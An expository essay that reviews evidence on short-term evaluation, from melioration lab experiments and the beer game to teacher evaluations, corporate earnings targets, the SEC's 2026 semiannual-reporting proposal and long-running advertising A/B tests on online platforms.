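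In the second half of the session, volunteers pressed the quick key almost 80% of the time on average. In a similar experiment from 1986, 16 of 17 people used the quick key more than the slow one, and over 40% of them used it at least 90% of the time. Nobody found the best strategy. These people kept whatever they earned over the whole session, so their reward had a long horizon. They had trouble with credit assignment, because they did not connect the long waits with their earlier key presses.

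Herrnstein and colleagues also varied how many presses the cost was spread over. For some volunteers, the waits depended on only the last three presses, so a quick press added 1.33 seconds to each of the next three waits. The total cost was still four seconds, but it arrived sooner. These volunteers pressed the quick key 46% of the time, compared with 85% among those whose waits depended on the last ten presses. This is good evidence that delay can cause the error even when the reward and the total cost stay the same. But spreading out the cost also made each part of it smaller, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the delay from the effect of the smaller parts.

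Delayed losses did not always mislead people. In another version, the coins differed in value instead of speed. The tempting key paid 0.3 cents more at once but took 0.06 cents off each of the next ten coins, so the later cost was again twice the immediate gain. Volunteers chose this key only about 30% of the time. The screen showed each coin's value as a number, whereas volunteers in the other version had to judge the waits themselves.

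Some people may have understood that the quick key slowed the coins down over the session but been too impatient to avoid it. To test this, the researchers had volunteers lose a cent with every coin. The best strategy was now to press the quick key constantly, because slower coins meant smaller losses. An impatient person would do this without understanding why. Volunteers came slightly closer to the best strategy when they were losing money, but the difference could have been due to chance.

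### Telling people about the later cost

If ignorance were the only cause of the problem, an explanation should solve it. Herrnstein and colleagues gave three groups of 12 people different instructions for the quick-and-slow game. The table shows the share of quick presses in the last third of the session.

| What the instructions added | Quick presses |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 86% |
| Repeating a choice may speed up or slow down either or both options | 73% |
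| Which option speeds both up and which slows both down | 40% |

Even in the best-informed group, only three people came close to the best strategy, and two still chose the quick option almost every time. In the group with the vaguer hint, the share of quick choices rose from 58% in the first two-thirds of the session to 73% in the last third, so experience made their choices worse. When the researchers asked people why they had ignored the instructions, some had no clear answer. Others said they had not fully believed them, or had stopped believing them after seeing their own results.

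Later experiments often used payments that depended on chance. Tunney and Shanks (2002), in *A Re-examination of Melioration and Rational Choice*, found that people chose well for the long run when the options differed in the size of the payment, but chose the immediate gain when the options differed in its probability. A period of practice without rewards overcame this problem. These results are evidence against melioration being a fixed human trait. They also fit the credit-assignment account, since a random payment is a poor clue to whether an earlier choice helped.

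In *Melioration Despite More Information*, Neth, Sims and Gray (2005) gave 22 students 500 choices between a tempting option and a patient one. The patient option paid three cents with probability 2p/3 and the tempting one with probability 1/3 + 2p/3, where p is the share of the last ten choices that went to the patient option. Always choosing the patient option would earn about $10, and always choosing the tempting one about $5. After every 10 or 100 choices, a screen compared the student's earnings with those of the best strategy. Nineteen of the 22 still favoured the tempting option, and more frequent reports made no measurable difference.

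The reports may have discouraged improvement. A student who has always chosen the tempting option and then switches completely will earn 9 cents on average over the next ten choices, because the payments still reflect the earlier choices. Carrying on as before would earn 10 cents, and the screen shows a target of 20. The first report therefore makes the switch look like a mistake, although the following ten choices would earn 20 cents. Neth and colleagues recognised that a sensible student might abandon the better strategy for this reason. Rahmandad's simulated firm faced the same problem when it raised its spending on product development.

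The kind of information people receive also matters. In *Short-term gains, long-term pains*, Gureckis and Love (2009) found that people resisted short-term rewards better when visual cues matched the underlying state of the task. In Neth's game, such a cue could show how many of the last ten choices were patient. In *You don't want to know what you're missing*, Otto and Love (2010) told people what they would have earned at each point by choosing the other option. This made them much worse at choosing for the long run, because it drew attention to the immediate advantage of the tempting option. In a factory, the helpful cue would be like a gauge of machine wear, and the harmful information would be like a report of the output lost to today's maintenance.

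### Is melioration irrational?

Herrnstein saw these results as evidence against economists' assumption that people maximise their own benefit. Sims, Neth and colleagues (2013), in *Melioration as Rational Choice*, objected that the experimenters knew the payoff rule while the players had to discover it. They gave 12 students 800 choices with the same probabilities as in Neth's game. Seven students significantly favoured the tempting option and three favoured the patient one.

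The researchers then built a statistical model to determine what an ideal learner would have concluded from the same experience. The model had no built-in information about whether payments depended on past choices, how many past choices mattered, or which sequences were equivalent. Ten choices between two options can form 1,024 sequences, but only the number of patient choices affects the payments. The model had to infer this while also estimating the chance of payment in each situation.

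After 400 choices, about half the students had seen evidence that would have led this learner to rate constant patience as the worst strategy. When the learner made its own choices, it also came to favour the tempting option, even though its objective was to maximise long-run earnings. When it chose at random, it needed more than 20,000 choices to learn that patience paid better, which would take a person nearly 24 hours. Choosing the patient option three times in four did not help, because the tempting option then paid almost every time the learner tried it and so looked even better.

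The model learned much faster if it tended to stay with one option for several choices before switching. Long runs let the effects of a choice build up until they are visible, while frequent switching mixes the effects of both options. The students had no way of knowing that long runs would help. The model's result suggests that a manager who tries a new policy should keep it long enough to see its later effects before judging it.

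Whether the students behaved rationally depends partly on what they could have assumed from the start. The ideal learner considered a very wide range of payoff rules possible. People tend to expect straight-line relationships, which would have been correct in this game, so a person might learn faster than the ideal learner, as Sims and colleagues acknowledge. Their estimate of 20,000 choices also applies to random payments, whereas in Herrnstein's game the last ten presses exactly determined the waits. Many people in that game knew which option slowed everything down and still kept choosing it.

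Some evidence suggests that temptation plays a part. Sims and colleagues cite one study in which people recovering from drug addiction favoured the tempting option more than others did, and another in which more impulsive people did the same. They suggest that impulsive people may simply switch between options more often, which would make the rule harder to learn. That is possible, but it does not explain why people would ignore a rule they had been told.

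### The beer game

In the coin games, each person's earnings depended only on their own choices. The beer distribution game, a training exercise from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), adds other people and a supply chain. John Sterman analysed the game in a 1987 working paper, *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, which became a journal article in 1989.

Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week they fill the orders they receive, then decide how much beer to order from the next player up the chain. The factory decides how much to brew instead. Orders take about four weeks to arrive, or longer if the supplier has run out, and the factory's beer takes about three. Each case in stock costs $0.50 a week, and each case ordered but not yet supplied costs $1. Players may not discuss their plans, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. Customers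 want four cases a week at first, then eight from week five onwards.

Sterman analysed 11 games with 44 players, including students and senior executives. Teams ran up average costs of $2,028, compared with a benchmark of $204. Players ran short of beer, ordered heavily, and then had far too much when their orders arrived. The swings in orders grew along the supply chain from retailers to factories. Retailers' orders peaked at an average of 15 cases a week and factories' at 32, although customers never ordered more than eight.

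To find the cause, Sterman fitted a simple rule to each player's decisions:

order = expected demand + α × (target − stock − β × beer already on order)

Here α is the share of a shortage that the player tries to correct each week, and β is the share of the beer on order that the player takes into account. The rule explained about 70% of the variation in orders. The average β was 0.34, and only five of the 44 players had a β above two-thirds. Sterman compares a player with a low β to a hungry diner who keeps ordering dinners until the first one arrives.

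One factory player had an α of 0.65 and a β of 0. With these values, a player who is 30 cases short orders about 20 extra cases a week for three weeks before any arrive, and so ends up with about twice as many as needed. The actual player's weekly orders reached 50 cases, and the factory's stock later rose to 69. Another factory player took all the beer on order into account and placed steadier orders than the ones they received, which shows that good decisions were possible with the information available.

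The benchmark came from simulated teams that used the same rule with α and β both equal to 1. Sterman found these values by trying many settings on this particular game, which the players could not do, so the tenfold difference in cost somewhat overstates their mistakes. But he had also discarded games with serious bookkeeping errors, which tended to have higher costs.

After the game, players sketched what they thought customers had ordered. Most drew orders rising to between 12 and 40 cases a week and then collapsing. They blamed the customers for their losses, and some did not believe the real figures. Many thought better forecasts of demand would have helped. But a player who ignores beer already on order will order too much even with a perfect forecast, so players who blame customer demand for their losses are likely to repeat them.

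Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, tested whether uncertainty about customer demand caused the swings in orders. They removed the usual operational causes and made sure that every player knew the probabilities of different levels of demand, but the swings continued. This weakens the argument that players were only responding sensibly to unknown demand, although each player still had to guess what the others would order. The delays also remained, so neither version of the game measures how much they contribute to the problem.

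### From players to organisations

American industry shows a pattern similar to that of the beer game. Sterman found that from 1947 to 1987, production of consumer goods typically varied by about 6% around its long-term trend, while production of raw and other basic materials varied by 10%. But many things affect industrial production, and Sterman did not think that managers simply forget what they have ordered. More likely, competing firms can't see one another's plans, so each may respond to a shortage by building a new plant, and together they build too many.

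A company also has resources that these players lacked. It keeps records for years, whereas the coin games lasted about an hour and the beer game about 90 minutes. Its departments can talk to each other, and it can ask an adviser who has seen the same mistake elsewhere. Herrnstein and colleagues suggest that people outside the laboratory rely on customs, such as fixed working hours and three meals a day, to protect themselves from choices that look good only at the time. They also think people recognise such mistakes more easily in others, because an observer does not feel the temptation. A factory with a fixed maintenance day and an outside inspector would have both kinds of protection, but these experiments did not test either.

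## Field data from universities, companies and governments

In the coin games, the full loss from a choice came within ten presses. A calculus teacher's effect may not show until a student takes aeronautics a year or more later, and by then the university has usually rated the teacher on the calculus course alone. *Does Professor Quality Matter?* (Carrell and West, 2010) measured both the early and late results of teaching at the US Air Force Academy, where unusual rules allow fair comparisons between teachers.

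### Calculus at the Air Force Academy

At most universities, students choose their teachers. If able students seek out a famous lecturer, that lecturer's students will do well in exams even if the teaching is poor. The Academy's registrar instead spreads women and male athletes evenly across classes of about 20, then assigns the other students at random. Carrell and West compared the real classes with thousands of simulated random ones and found almost no sign that more able students ended up with particular professors.

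All calculus students follow the same syllabus and sit the same exams. Each professor marks the same question for every student, so a lenient professor can't raise the marks of one class alone. Every student must then take further courses that build on calculus, including several in engineering. Even students who plan to major in history must take them, so poorly prepared students can't disappear from the data by dropping the subject.

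The data cover 10,534 students and 421 teachers. Differences between calculus professors had a real but small effect on marks. Students of a professor one standard deviation above average (better than about 84% of colleagues) scored 0.05 standard deviations higher in calculus, or about 0.6% of the final mark. The calculus professor's effect on later courses, which other people taught, was also 0.05 standard deviations.

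The professors who raised calculus scores were generally not the ones who raised later scores. Students of higher-rated professors did better in calculus and worse afterwards. This held for all six evaluation questions that Carrell and West report, including one on how much students felt they had learned. The professor who ranked last for later achievement ranked sixth in the evaluations and seventh for calculus results.

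Carrell and West conclude that professors who excel at raising immediate scores harm their students' later performance. They report a correlation of −0.68 between professors' rankings on the two measures, but this probably exaggerates the conflict. They estimated both effects in one statistical model, which also allows for luck, since a class that happens to be strong will do well in both calculus and later courses. In their estimates, this luck affects both results almost equally, so the model attributes little to the professor when a class does well in both and more when the results diverge. That pushes each professor's two estimates in opposite directions. The model's direct estimate of the relationship between the two effects implies a correlation of only about −0.15, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The same problem may also make the link between good student evaluations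 and poor later results look stronger than it is. The safer conclusion is that neither calculus scores nor student evaluations identified the professors who prepared students well.

A calculus exam is a proxy for lasting knowledge, and research on schools also suggests that such proxies can be poor. Carrell and West cite one study in which only 20% of a teacher's effect on test scores lasted into the next year. In another, about half of the effect on mathematics scores lasted one year and none lasted two.

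Professors at the Academy see the exam in advance, so some may teach mainly what it covers while others teach the subject more broadly. This would fit the finding that students of professors with more than three years' teaching experience did worse in calculus but better later. But students with disappointing calculus grades may also have worked harder afterwards, so a professor could rank highly for later achievement partly because the calculus course went badly. The data can't separate these explanations.

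Random assignment of students lets the study measure professors' effects on scores, but not how evaluations affected the professors, because professors were not randomly assigned to be evaluated or not. A university that promotes people on student ratings would be rewarding a poor proxy, but the study contains little evidence of drift. Each professor's effect was fairly stable from year to year. If professors gradually learned to please students at the expense of later learning, the most experienced professors' students should have had the worst later results, but they had better ones. This is weak evidence against drift, since the Academy's junior lecturers are typically young military officers with master's degrees and differ from senior professors in more than experience.

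### What executives say they would give up

Company executives often know what a decision will cost in the long term. In *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2005), Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal surveyed about 400 of them on how they manage earnings, meaning reported profits. Some 78% said they would sacrifice at least a small amount of long-term value to make earnings smoother, a result the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) cites in *Semiannual Reporting* (2026), a proposed rule on company reports. About 80% said they would cut discretionary spending, such as research, advertising and maintenance, to meet an earnings target.

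According to *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism* (Terry, 2023), around 90% of managers in the survey reported pressure to meet short-term profit targets, and almost half would reject a project worth more than it cost if accepting it meant missing stock-market analysts' profit forecasts.

These executives are more like the team leaders with their pack counts than the volunteers in the coin games, because they can see the later loss coming. Still, what people say they would do is an uncertain guide to what they have done, and a "small amount" of value could be very small. An executive might also sincerely believe that steady earnings reassure investors enough to justify the lost value. The survey establishes a motive, but company accounts are better evidence of behaviour.

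### Research spending near the forecast

Terry looked for short-termism in the accounts of about 1,500 US companies from 1990 to 2018. Analysts publish forecasts of each company's profit for the year, and the press compares the result with the median forecast. Terry found noticeably few narrow misses and a cluster of companies that hit the forecast or just exceeded it. If companies adjusted nothing to meet the forecast, narrow misses should be about as common as narrow successes.

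US accounting rules make companies subtract research spending from profit immediately, so a company that spends $10 million less on research this year reports $10 million more profit before tax. Cutting $10 million from a new building raises this year's profit much less, because the company spreads that cost over the building's life. If companies are cutting spending to meet a profit forecast, we would therefore expect them to cut research more than construction.

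Terry compared companies that had just met the forecast with companies that had just missed it.

| Outcome | Companies just meeting the forecast |
|---|---|
| Growth in research spending | 4.4 percentage points lower |
| Growth in selling and administrative spending | 3.5 percentage points lower |
| Growth in spending on buildings and equipment | 2.0 percentage points lower, but could be chance |
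| Total pay of the top executives | 3.6% higher |
| Chance that a top executive leaves within a year | 2.8 percentage points lower |

The number of new patents over the following four years also grew 23 percentage points more slowly at companies that had just met the forecast. This suggests that the cuts were not just research relabelled as something else, although a patent count treats trivial and important inventions equally. When Terry weighted patents by how often later patents cited them, the difference was smaller and less certain.

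Terry says that the comparison between companies on either side of the forecast line is not causal. Managers can influence which side their company falls on, and the two groups could differ before anyone changes the research budget. A company with healthy sales can reach its forecast by trimming research slightly, while one in serious trouble may miss however much it cuts. Terry uses the gap in research spending at the line to detect manipulation, not to measure how meeting a forecast affects a company. The gap in building and equipment spending is smaller and less certain, which supports interpreting the research gap as manipulation, because general caution about the future should have reduced both kinds of investment.

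The results resemble the behaviour in Stein's model, in which managers inflate earnings even though investors allow for it. But Terry gives a different reason for the pressure. In Terry's model, managers enjoy running large research programmes and would overspend on them if left alone. Owners respond by penalising managers who miss profit targets, which raises the value of the average company by about 1%. Owners may therefore have good reason to keep a short-term target even though it sometimes makes managers cut useful research.

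Society still loses, because when one company cuts its research, its competitors, suppliers and customers miss out on some future knowledge that they would have gained without paying for it. None of that loss appears in the company's own value. Terry estimates that without short-term pressure, US economic growth would be about 0.05 percentage points a year higher, which would add roughly 2.5% to output over 50 years. The loss to others goes uncounted because each company is judged in isolation. A longer horizon would not fully correct that, just as it would not stop firms from waiting to copy a rival's technology.

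The growth estimate comes from the model, which Terry fitted to the company data, so it depends on how much managers want to overspend and how far knowledge spreads. An earlier draft of *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism* put the loss at 0.1% a year, twice the published figure. When Terry varied many of the assumptions, the size of the loss changed but the pattern remained similar.

### When executives' shares vest

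Companies often pay executives partly in shares that they may not sell until the shares "vest" on a set date. An executive with many shares about to vest has a strong interest in the share price on that date. *The Long-Term Consequences of Short-Term Incentives* (Edmans, Fang and Huang, 2022) examines what chief executives do at such times.

Companies were more likely to buy back their own shares and announce takeovers of other companies when more of their chief executive's shares were vesting. Both can raise the share price for a while. Shareholders' returns were poorer over the two to three years after these buybacks and over the four years after these takeovers. The companies also more often had to admit later that they had overpaid for the companies they bought.

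This is better evidence of a cause than Terry's comparison because boards usually fix vesting dates when they grant the shares, often years in advance. A chief executive can't easily move the date to suit a promising takeover, so the incentive rises and falls for reasons mostly unrelated to current opportunities. The dates are not random, however. A board may have set them to coincide with the planned end of a project, or they may fall at a stage in the chief executive's job when large deals are more likely anyway.

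Edmans, Fang and Huang found that chief executives tended to sell their own shares soon after the company bought shares back. This is evidence against an innocent explanation of the buybacks, that the chief executive thought the shares were cheap, because a chief executive who thought so would have had reason to keep their own.

### Voters and disasters

Shareholders can see a company's share price fall after a bad takeover, but citizens rarely notice when a government prevents a flood. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Healy and Malhotra compared county-level voting in US presidential elections with federal spending on disaster relief and on preparedness, which reduces damage from future disasters. The president's party gained votes where the government had spent more on relief, but the researchers detected no gain from spending on preparedness.

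Healy and Malhotra also compared preparedness spending with later damage and estimated that each dollar spent prevented about $15 of future damage. They infer that the way people vote leads governments to spend too little on prevention. If the estimate is even half right, a president who moved money from relief to preparedness would save the country a great deal but could lose votes.

The voting result is less secure than the results from the Academy because disaster money isn't assigned at random. Presidents may send relief to places where they expect it to win votes. The study also measures voters' behaviour more directly than officials' response to it. Governments spent much less on preparedness than on relief, so any effect of preparedness spending on votes is harder to detect. The $15 figure depends on which disasters happened to strike during the years studied. It is also an average,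 and the next dollar might do less if officials had already paid for the most useful projects.

Either of two faults could explain the voters' behaviour. Preparedness may bring benefits only after the next election, in which case a longer term of office would give presidents more reason to invest in it. The other possible fault is in credit assignment, because a voter whose house did not flood has no easy way to know that a new drainage channel made the difference. That problem would remain even if presidents served for 20 years. Repenning and Sterman's factory managers had the same problem with breakdowns that maintenance had prevented. An official estimate of avoided damage, published after each storm, might help more than a longer term, though Healy and Malhotra did not test one.

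### The sceptics' case

Steven Kaplan, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued in *Are U.S. Companies Too Short-Term Oriented?* (2017) that if companies had been sacrificing their future for decades, the damage should be visible by now. Critics were already warning around 1980 that American managers cared too much about immediate results, yet corporate profits are now high. Investors also pay high prices relative to current earnings, which would be odd if they cared only about the next few quarters. *Are US Firms and Markets Becoming more short term oriented* lists these high prices among the reasons to doubt that companies are sacrificing their future, along with company research spending at an all-time high.

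Mark Roe, a law professor at Harvard, reached a similar view in *Stock Market Short-Termism's Impact* (2018). Investment in buildings and equipment has weakened in the United States, but also in other rich countries where stock markets put much less pressure on companies. Roe therefore doubts that the stock market is the main cause. Shareholders can also invest the money they receive from share buybacks in younger firms. One company may well neglect its future without the whole economy doing so, if venture capitalists and private firms take up the projects it drops. A writer in Fortune (2025) gave the examples of Amazon, Google and Meta, which all report quarterly and still spend billions on long-term projects.

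These arguments are more convincing against a catastrophe than against a moderate loss. Research spending can reach a record and still be lower than it would have been without pressure to meet forecasts. High share prices may reflect low interest rates, and high profits may reflect weak competition. Terry's estimated loss of 0.05 percentage points of growth a year would be practically invisible in national statistics, because growth often changes by a point or more from year to year.

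The sceptics are right that the company evidence is narrow. In Terry's data on profit forecasts, about 3% of annual results fell at or just above the forecast. A large difference among those companies need not mean a large difference among the other 97%, although companies that beat the forecast comfortably may also have cut research to do so. It is reasonable to accept both that some executives harm their companies to meet a target and that American business as a whole has not drifted into decline. Citing executives' confessions as proof of a national crisis goes well beyond the evidence, as does citing Amazon as proof that nothing is wrong.

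### Paying executives for long-term results

A company could make its executives care about later years by linking more of their pay to long-term performance. Comparing companies that do this with companies that don't would mislead, because a board that chooses long-term pay may be more far-sighted in other ways. Flammer and Bansal's *Does a Long-Term Orientation Create Value?* (2017) instead compares US companies where shareholder proposals for such pay narrowly passed with those where they narrowly failed. A company where 51% of votes favoured a proposal is probably much like one where 49% did, apart from the result.

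Companies where the proposal narrowly passed later had higher value and better operating performance than companies where it narrowly failed. They also invested more in innovation and in relations with groups such as employees and customers. This is stronger causal evidence than the comparison of companies just above and just below their profit forecasts, because managers have considerable control over whether profit ends up a cent above the forecast. They can lobby shareholders before a vote, but they usually can't control the result to within a percentage point.

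The result appears to conflict with Terry's conclusion that short-term pressure makes the average company more valuable. This may be partly because Flammer and Bansal studied companies with close votes, where shareholders holding about half the votes think the board has set pay badly. Long-term pay may help these companies without helping most others. Terry's 1% also comes from a model that assumes managers tend to overspend on research, whereas Flammer and Bansal observed what companies did after the vote. Their evidence should count for more when the companies are like those in their sample, but applying it to a company whose shareholders are content with the board would be a guess.

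### Reporting less often

Many critics of short-termism want companies to report less often. The SEC at first required US companies to report only once a year. It required half-yearly reports from 1955 and quarterly ones from 1970, and some companies began reporting more often before they had to. Researchers have used these changes to compare companies before and after they started reporting more frequently.

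Kraft and colleagues (2018), whose work the SEC reviews in its proposal, found that investment fell substantially after companies began reporting more often between 1950 and 1970. Fu and colleagues (2020) found less innovation in the same period. Both groups attribute these results to managers' shorter horizons. But Fu and colleagues (2012), also studying this period, found that frequent reports narrowed the gap between well-informed and poorly informed investors and made it cheaper for companies to raise money. Companies' choice to report early was not random, and accounting and computing have changed in the half century since.

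Results from other countries conflict. European companies that had to switch from half-yearly to quarterly reports more often overproduced or cut discretionary spending, both of which raise current profit. Overproduction raises it by spreading fixed costs over more goods, some of which go into storage. In Singapore, whether a company had to report quarterly depended on its size, so researchers could compare companies just above and just below the cutoff. Quarterly reporting lowered the value of smaller companies, but the researchers found no sign that it made managers near the cutoff short-sighted about investment.

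Britain required companies to report quarterly from 2007 to 2014. A study by the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, found that introducing the rule had no significant effect on investment. This is only limited evidence against critics of quarterly reporting, because the British reports contained little detail. Companies had to describe their position only in general terms, and many gave no sales or earnings figures, so their managers can't have felt much pressure to improve those figures. The SEC describes the evidence on companies' decisions as mixed, which seems fair.

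Even if reporting less often lengthens managers' horizons, investors find out later about a bad strategy and have less chance to object before it does more harm. The SEC also doubts that the reporting calendar has much influence on projects that take five or ten years to pay off, and suggests that executive pay and companies' own earnings forecasts may matter more. The Regulatory Review's *Assessing the Frequency of Quarterly Earnings Reports* (2022) describes scholars who blame the forecasts. One of them, James Park, proposes that companies publish projected earnings each quarter along with the assumptions behind them, so that investors would react less to small surprises.

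Terry found that managers cut research to meet forecasts of annual profit, which weakens the case for half-yearly reports. A company that stopped publishing first-quarter and third-quarter figures would still report an annual result, and analysts would still forecast it.

### The US proposal in late 2026

In May 2026 the SEC proposed letting companies replace their three quarterly reports each year with one half-yearly report. They would still file an annual report. The SEC estimates that each company that switched would save about $198,000 a year in direct costs.

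FCLTGlobal (2026), which promotes long-term investing, supports the change, arguing that the quarterly cycle distorts managers' decisions. The Council of Institutional Investors' *Comment Letter on the SEC's Proposal to Replace Quarterly Reporting* (2026) opposes it, arguing that quarterly reports help investors check whether a company's share price is realistic. Most of the public response has been hostile. The SEC received more than 200,000 letters, according to Governance Intelligence's *10-Q reform critics are misunderstanding proposal, says SEC chair Paul Atkins* (2026). The law firm Goodwin found in *Semiannual Reporting* (2026) that about 99% of the individually filed letters opposed the proposal. Atkins replied that many of the writers had misunderstood it, since no company would have to report less often. The number of letters is evidence of how strongly people feel, but not of whether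 quarterly reports shorten managers' horizons.

Accounting researchers disagree about the SEC's proposal to replace quarterly reporting. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Comment Letter on the SEC's Proposal to Replace Quarterly Reporting* (2026) supports an optional rule because no single frequency suits every company. It cites a study of more than 240,000 company filings from 1996 to 2006. In about 80% of cases, the company had announced its quarterly earnings before filing the formal report, and its share price barely moved when the report appeared. The letter takes this as evidence that investors would lose little. Managers might also gain little freedom, because a company could drop the formal report but keep announcing quarterly earnings to investors who expect them. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?*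 (2026) argues that the SEC has overstated the benefits and understated the harms.

In early December 2026, the SEC's *Comments on Proposed Rule on Semiannual Reporting* (2026) still listed the rule as proposed. SEC staff had met with the Council of Institutional Investors and a law firm about it as recently as November 24.

If the SEC adopts the rule, researchers will be able to compare companies that switch with those that don't, but the results will be hard to interpret because companies choose whether to switch. A young biotechnology company with no sales might switch because its investors care about drug trials and hardly look at quarterly profit, and its research spending would probably have grown anyway. The SEC could learn more by randomly choosing which willing companies may switch in the first few years, much as the Air Force Academy's registrar randomly assigns students to calculus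 classes.

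## Long-running experiments on online platforms

Internet companies compare versions of a product with A/B tests, in which they show version A to one random group of users and version B to another, then compare what the two groups do. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop of 26 specialists, most of them from 15 online platforms. It reports that large platforms run between 10,000 and more than 100,000 such experiments a year, and that most last two weeks or less.

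A two-week A/B test is a form of myopic evaluation because the company judges each change in isolation and soon after introducing it. Random assignment makes the result trustworthy for those two weeks, but users bring habits from the old version, and the test usually ends before those habits change.

### Why more advertising looks good at first

Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*, split a site's advertising revenue into four parts:

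revenue = visits × ads shown per visit × clicks per ad × price per click

Showing more ads can raise a site's revenue the same day, but visits and click rates may fall later as people come less often or learn to ignore the ads. Suppose a site has 100 visits with four ads each, people click on 2% of the ads, and each click earns $1. Revenue is $8. With five ads per visit, it rises to $10, and the change looks successful in a short test. If visits later fall by 10% and the click rate drops to 1.7%, the site earns $7.65, less than the original $8.

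Habits can take months to change. According to Sigerson and colleagues' specialists, a new ranking of social media posts takes about a month to have half its final effect on the number of daily users. If the remaining effect halves every month, a test would detect about 15% of the final effect after one week, 28% after two weeks and 88% after three months.

### How Google measured learned habits

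Google's search advertising team wanted to know whether people learn to stop clicking on ads after seeing bad ones, which the team called ads blindness, and whether good ads have the opposite effect. Running a test for longer was not enough, because a long test mixes the immediate effect of the new ads with the effect of changed habits. The second effect is often much smaller, so a seasonal swing in the first can hide it completely. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) explains how the team separated the two.

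| Period | Control group sees | Test group sees | What a difference between the groups means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | A | A | The groups were not alike to begin with |
| Treatment, often about three months | A | B | Immediate effect and changed habits together |
| After | A | A | Changed habits alone |

In the last period, both groups see the same ads, so only their past experience differs. If the control group clicks on ten of every thousand ads and the test group clicks on nine, the test group has become 10% less willing to click.

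Nobody could learn anything about habits until the treatment ended, so the team added another group. Each day, Google picked a fresh random set of browsers that normally received A and showed them B for that day only. These people saw the same ads as the long-term test group but had no history with B, so the difference between the two groups measured how much the long-term group had learned.

Hohnhold and colleagues used this daily comparison to follow ten changes to the number or ranking of ads. In each case, willingness to click moved gradually towards a new stable level, which depended on the quality of the ads that people had been seeing. The curves roughly fitted

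change after t days = final change × (1 − e^(−kt))

where k is the speed of learning, and one value of k served for all ten. The learning is an average over each group, so it could come from everyone changing slightly or from a few people changing a lot.

The team then built a model to predict these changes from short-term measurements. *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), the team's paper, identifies the model's two main inputs as the ad's relevance to the search and the quality of the page it links to. With the model, Google could estimate the long-term effect of a change without running a three-month study each time. Each study had supplied only one data point, so the team had very few and kept the model simple to avoid fitting noise. The model covered changes in which ads appeared. Hohnhold and colleagues found users' reactions to changes in page design much harder to model.

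Google acted on the results in 2011 by changing the auction that decides which ads appear, giving more weight to people's satisfaction after they click. The learned effects were especially strong on smartphones, and Google cut the number of ads in mobile search by about half over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that this was good for both users and the business, though they were Google employees and gave no revenue figures. If they are right, Google had been showing about twice as many mobile ads as was in its own interest, despite having exceptionally good short-term data.

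The method has been less necessary at Microsoft, where *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) describes a way to estimate user learning from an ordinary test, without the extra groups. This alternative is easier to run, but seasonal changes can distort its estimates more easily.

### Twenty-one months of radio advertising

From June 2014 to April 2016, long enough for listeners' habits to settle, the music service Pandora randomly assigned listeners to nine levels and patterns of audio advertising. Each group had about 1.8 million people, and a control group had 18 million more. Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024) analysed the results in *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*. Because Pandora could not always find an advertiser for a slot, the groups actually heard between 2.7 and 5.0 ads an hour.

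By the final month, each extra ad per hour had reduced listening time by about 2.1%. Only about 18% of this loss came from people listening for less time on the days they used Pandora. The rest came in roughly equal parts from people listening on fewer days and from people not listening at all that month. Annoyed listeners seem to gradually stop coming back, and rarely switch off during an ad.

The effect of advertising on listening grew for a year and levelled off after 12 to 15 months. A 1% increase in advertising reduced listening by about 0.02% at first and by 0.07% eventually, so a test of a month or two could have underestimated the loss by a factor of three. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* reports a second Pandora experiment, with more than seven million users over 18 months. The effect on listening again took over a year to settle, while the effect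 on paid subscriptions settled in under six months.

A short test would still have shown the correct direction of the effect, and might have led to the right decision. At the long-run rate, 10% more advertising reduces listening on Pandora by 0.7%, so people still hear about 9% more ads in total. More advertising also led some listeners to buy the ad-free version. Goli and colleagues had agreed with Pandora not to discuss what the company should do, and these figures alone do not show whether it ran too many ads.

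LinkedIn's results look milder. Yan and colleagues combined long-term groups of about a million members each with a version of Google's daily comparison. Showing more ads lowered members' willingness to click over time, but this learned effect was much smaller than the immediate one. The researchers reported the learned effects after only three months, when most had not levelled off. Infrequent visitors also adapted more slowly than daily users, so a short test mostly measures the reactions of a site's most frequent visitors.

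### Nine years without ads on Facebook

Since 2013, Facebook has kept a random 0.5% of its users almost entirely free of advertising. These users are a holdout group, which a company leaves out of a change so that it can measure the long-term effect on everyone else. Facebook assigns people to the group when they open an account and does not tell them.

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2024), in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, surveyed 53,166 users from 13 countries in 2022, some from the holdout group and some who saw ads as usual. They asked each person whether they would give up Facebook for a month for a given sum, between $5 and $100 in the United States. Respondents knew the offer might be real, and for 2% of them it was. The median user without ads wanted $31.95 and the median user with ads wanted $31.04, a difference that could be due to chance. The study could reliably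 have detected a difference of about $3.18, or 10%.

People who saw ads spent 9.4% less time on Facebook than those who didn't, but valued it about as much. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the ads may have led them to other websites, and conclude that time spent is a poor measure of how ads affect the benefit users get.

The experiment is less informative about changing habits than its length suggests, because the researchers measured valuations only once. They also surveyed only people who still used Facebook, which left out anyone driven away by advertising. In slides on the study, Collis, Brynjolfsson and colleagues respond that the two groups had been on Facebook for similar lengths of time, which would be unlikely if ads had driven many people out. They found no sign that ads did more harm to long-standing users. Most of the researchers worked for Facebook's owner, Meta. The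 study compared normal advertising only with almost none, so the results can't rule out harm from heavier advertising.

### When more ads seem to help

*What People Really Think About Search Engine Ads* (Kinni, 2024) describes an experiment by Sahni and Zhang (2020) on a widely used American search engine. For two months in 2017, the search engine moved 17% of the ads at the top of its results to a less visible place for half of nearly three million users. These people then used the search engine less than those who saw the usual ads, which contradicts the idea that people merely put up with search ads. The drop was largest among people who also used other search engines and could most easily leave.

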